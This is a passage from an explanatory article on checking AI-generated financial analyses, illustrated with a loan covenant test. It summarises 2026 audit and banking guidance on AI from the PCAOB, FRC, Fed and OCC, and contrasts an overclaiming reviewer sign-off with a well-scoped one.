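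The kind of error can matter more than the overall detection rate. Among the stronger agents in MBABench-2.0, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures. If the same share applies here, 510 of the 600 wrong analyses have those causes and 90 have others. A reviewer who rebuilds each analysis from the AI's own description might catch all 90 and none of the 510. The chance that a passed analysis is wrong would then be 27%, barely lower than with no check.

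A bank can use the same table to decide whether a second check is worth paying for. Of the 1,622 analyses that pass the first check, the independent second check catches 111 wrong ones. If each wrong decision costs the bank 50,000, the second check saves about 3,400 per analysis on average. It is then easily worth an hour of someone's time, unless it only repeats the first check.

### What the rules require in late 2026

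The main American and British rules on audits and models rarely specify which check a reviewer should run on an AI's answer. Audit rules require a record that other people can follow, and the American guidance on bank models does not cover generative AI.

An amended version of AS 1215 takes effect on 15 December 2026. It doesn't mention AI, but it applies whatever tools the auditor used. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to learn from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained, what it concluded, and who did and reviewed the work and when. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusions on significant issues, and they can't delete anything once the file is complete. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments to two other standards cover technology-assisted analysis but don't address AI specifically (Federal Register, 2024).

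A loan officer doesn't have to follow AS 1215, but its test is worth using. A colleague who has never seen the loan should be able to repeat the checks from the reviewer's notes.

In March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance for British auditors that covers generative AI. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC describes it as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance explains how firms should apply existing auditing standards and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, creates no new ones. According to the FRC's *AI in Audit*, auditors must document AI tools on the audit file.

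The FRC lists five faults in AI output: invented information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. How much confidence the auditor needs depends on how they will rely on the output. The guidance suggests, as one safeguard, having the output reviewed by a second model or by the same model with different instructions. This is reasonable, but the evidence on correlated errors is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

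American banks have less guidance to follow. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as calculations in spreadsheets, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to the loan question, which is simple arithmetic done by generative AI.

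Banks still need controls when they use AI. The footnote says that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that generative AI is still subject to the general expectations that apply to all banks, and says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use it.

Some of the Federal Reserve's guidance to banks is also useful here. The Fed notes that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or method, but still expects a bank to understand how the model works and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

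The OCC framework, issued on 4 November 2026, partly fills the gap. It mainly covers generative and agentic AI, although it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Examiners may look at whether a bank has defined what a system is for, how it tests the system and what records it keeps. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published similar material, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

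The NAO's good-practice guide helps audit committees question how British government departments check the models behind important decisions. Its introduction criticizes inadequate sensitivity and scenario analysis. It doesn't mention generative AI, but this weakness matters just as much when an AI builds the model.

### Two sign-offs for the loan

Suppose the AI reports 1.16. The reviewer has calculated the same figure from the contract and the forecast, but has never seen the AI's workbook. This sign-off overclaims:

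> We have fully verified this analysis. A second AI system independently confirmed it, and the AI's reasoning is sound. The lowest ratio is 1.16, so the borrower will fail the test in year 1.

The figure is right, but a reader can't tell what "fully verified" covers. The second system may make the same mistakes as the first, and the reviewer hasn't seen enough of the reasoning to call it sound. "Will fail" is also a forecast stated as fact.

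Vague wording can mislead even when the work behind it was good. The FRC describes an AI tool that checks contracts for leases and summarizes those sections. An auditor who takes the result for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations in it. A good sign-off prevents this by stating its limits:

> I checked whether the loan meets the lender's test, which requires cash flow of at least 1.20 times the payment in each of the five years. It does not. The lowest ratio is 1.16, in year 1.
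>
> I took the loan terms from the contract dated 12 November 2026 and the cash flows from the company's forecast dated 16 November. I rolled the debt forward to confirm the payment of 250,456 and recalculated all five ratios. The contract uses cash flow before tax and applies the test from year 1. A second AI system, which did not see the first answer, also returned 1.16.
>
> I did not test whether the forecast is realistic. The AI supplied no workbook or script, so I do not know how it reached 1.16 or whether its method would work for another loan.
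>
> The result depends on the forecast and on the contract's definition of cash flow. The loan would pass if year 1's cash flow were at least 300,548 and nothing else changed. Use this result for this decision only, and repeat the calculation if either document changes.
>
> [Reviewer's name], 3 December 2026

The figure of 300,548 is 1.20 times the payment, rounded up. A year 1 forecast only 10,548 higher would reverse the result, so whoever makes the decision may have reason to ask the company how it arrived at 290,000.

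The reviewer's name matters, but it isn't enough without a description of the checks. The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework and states that the content was "reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". That may be enough for a policy document, since readers can judge the text themselves. A lender who read the same words under the figure "1.16" would know that someone had taken responsibility for it, but not whether that person had done the division by 250,456.

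The second sign-off also gives no percentage for the remaining risk. The reviewer could copy 7% from the illustrative table, but nobody has measured the rates needed to calculate the risk for this loan.
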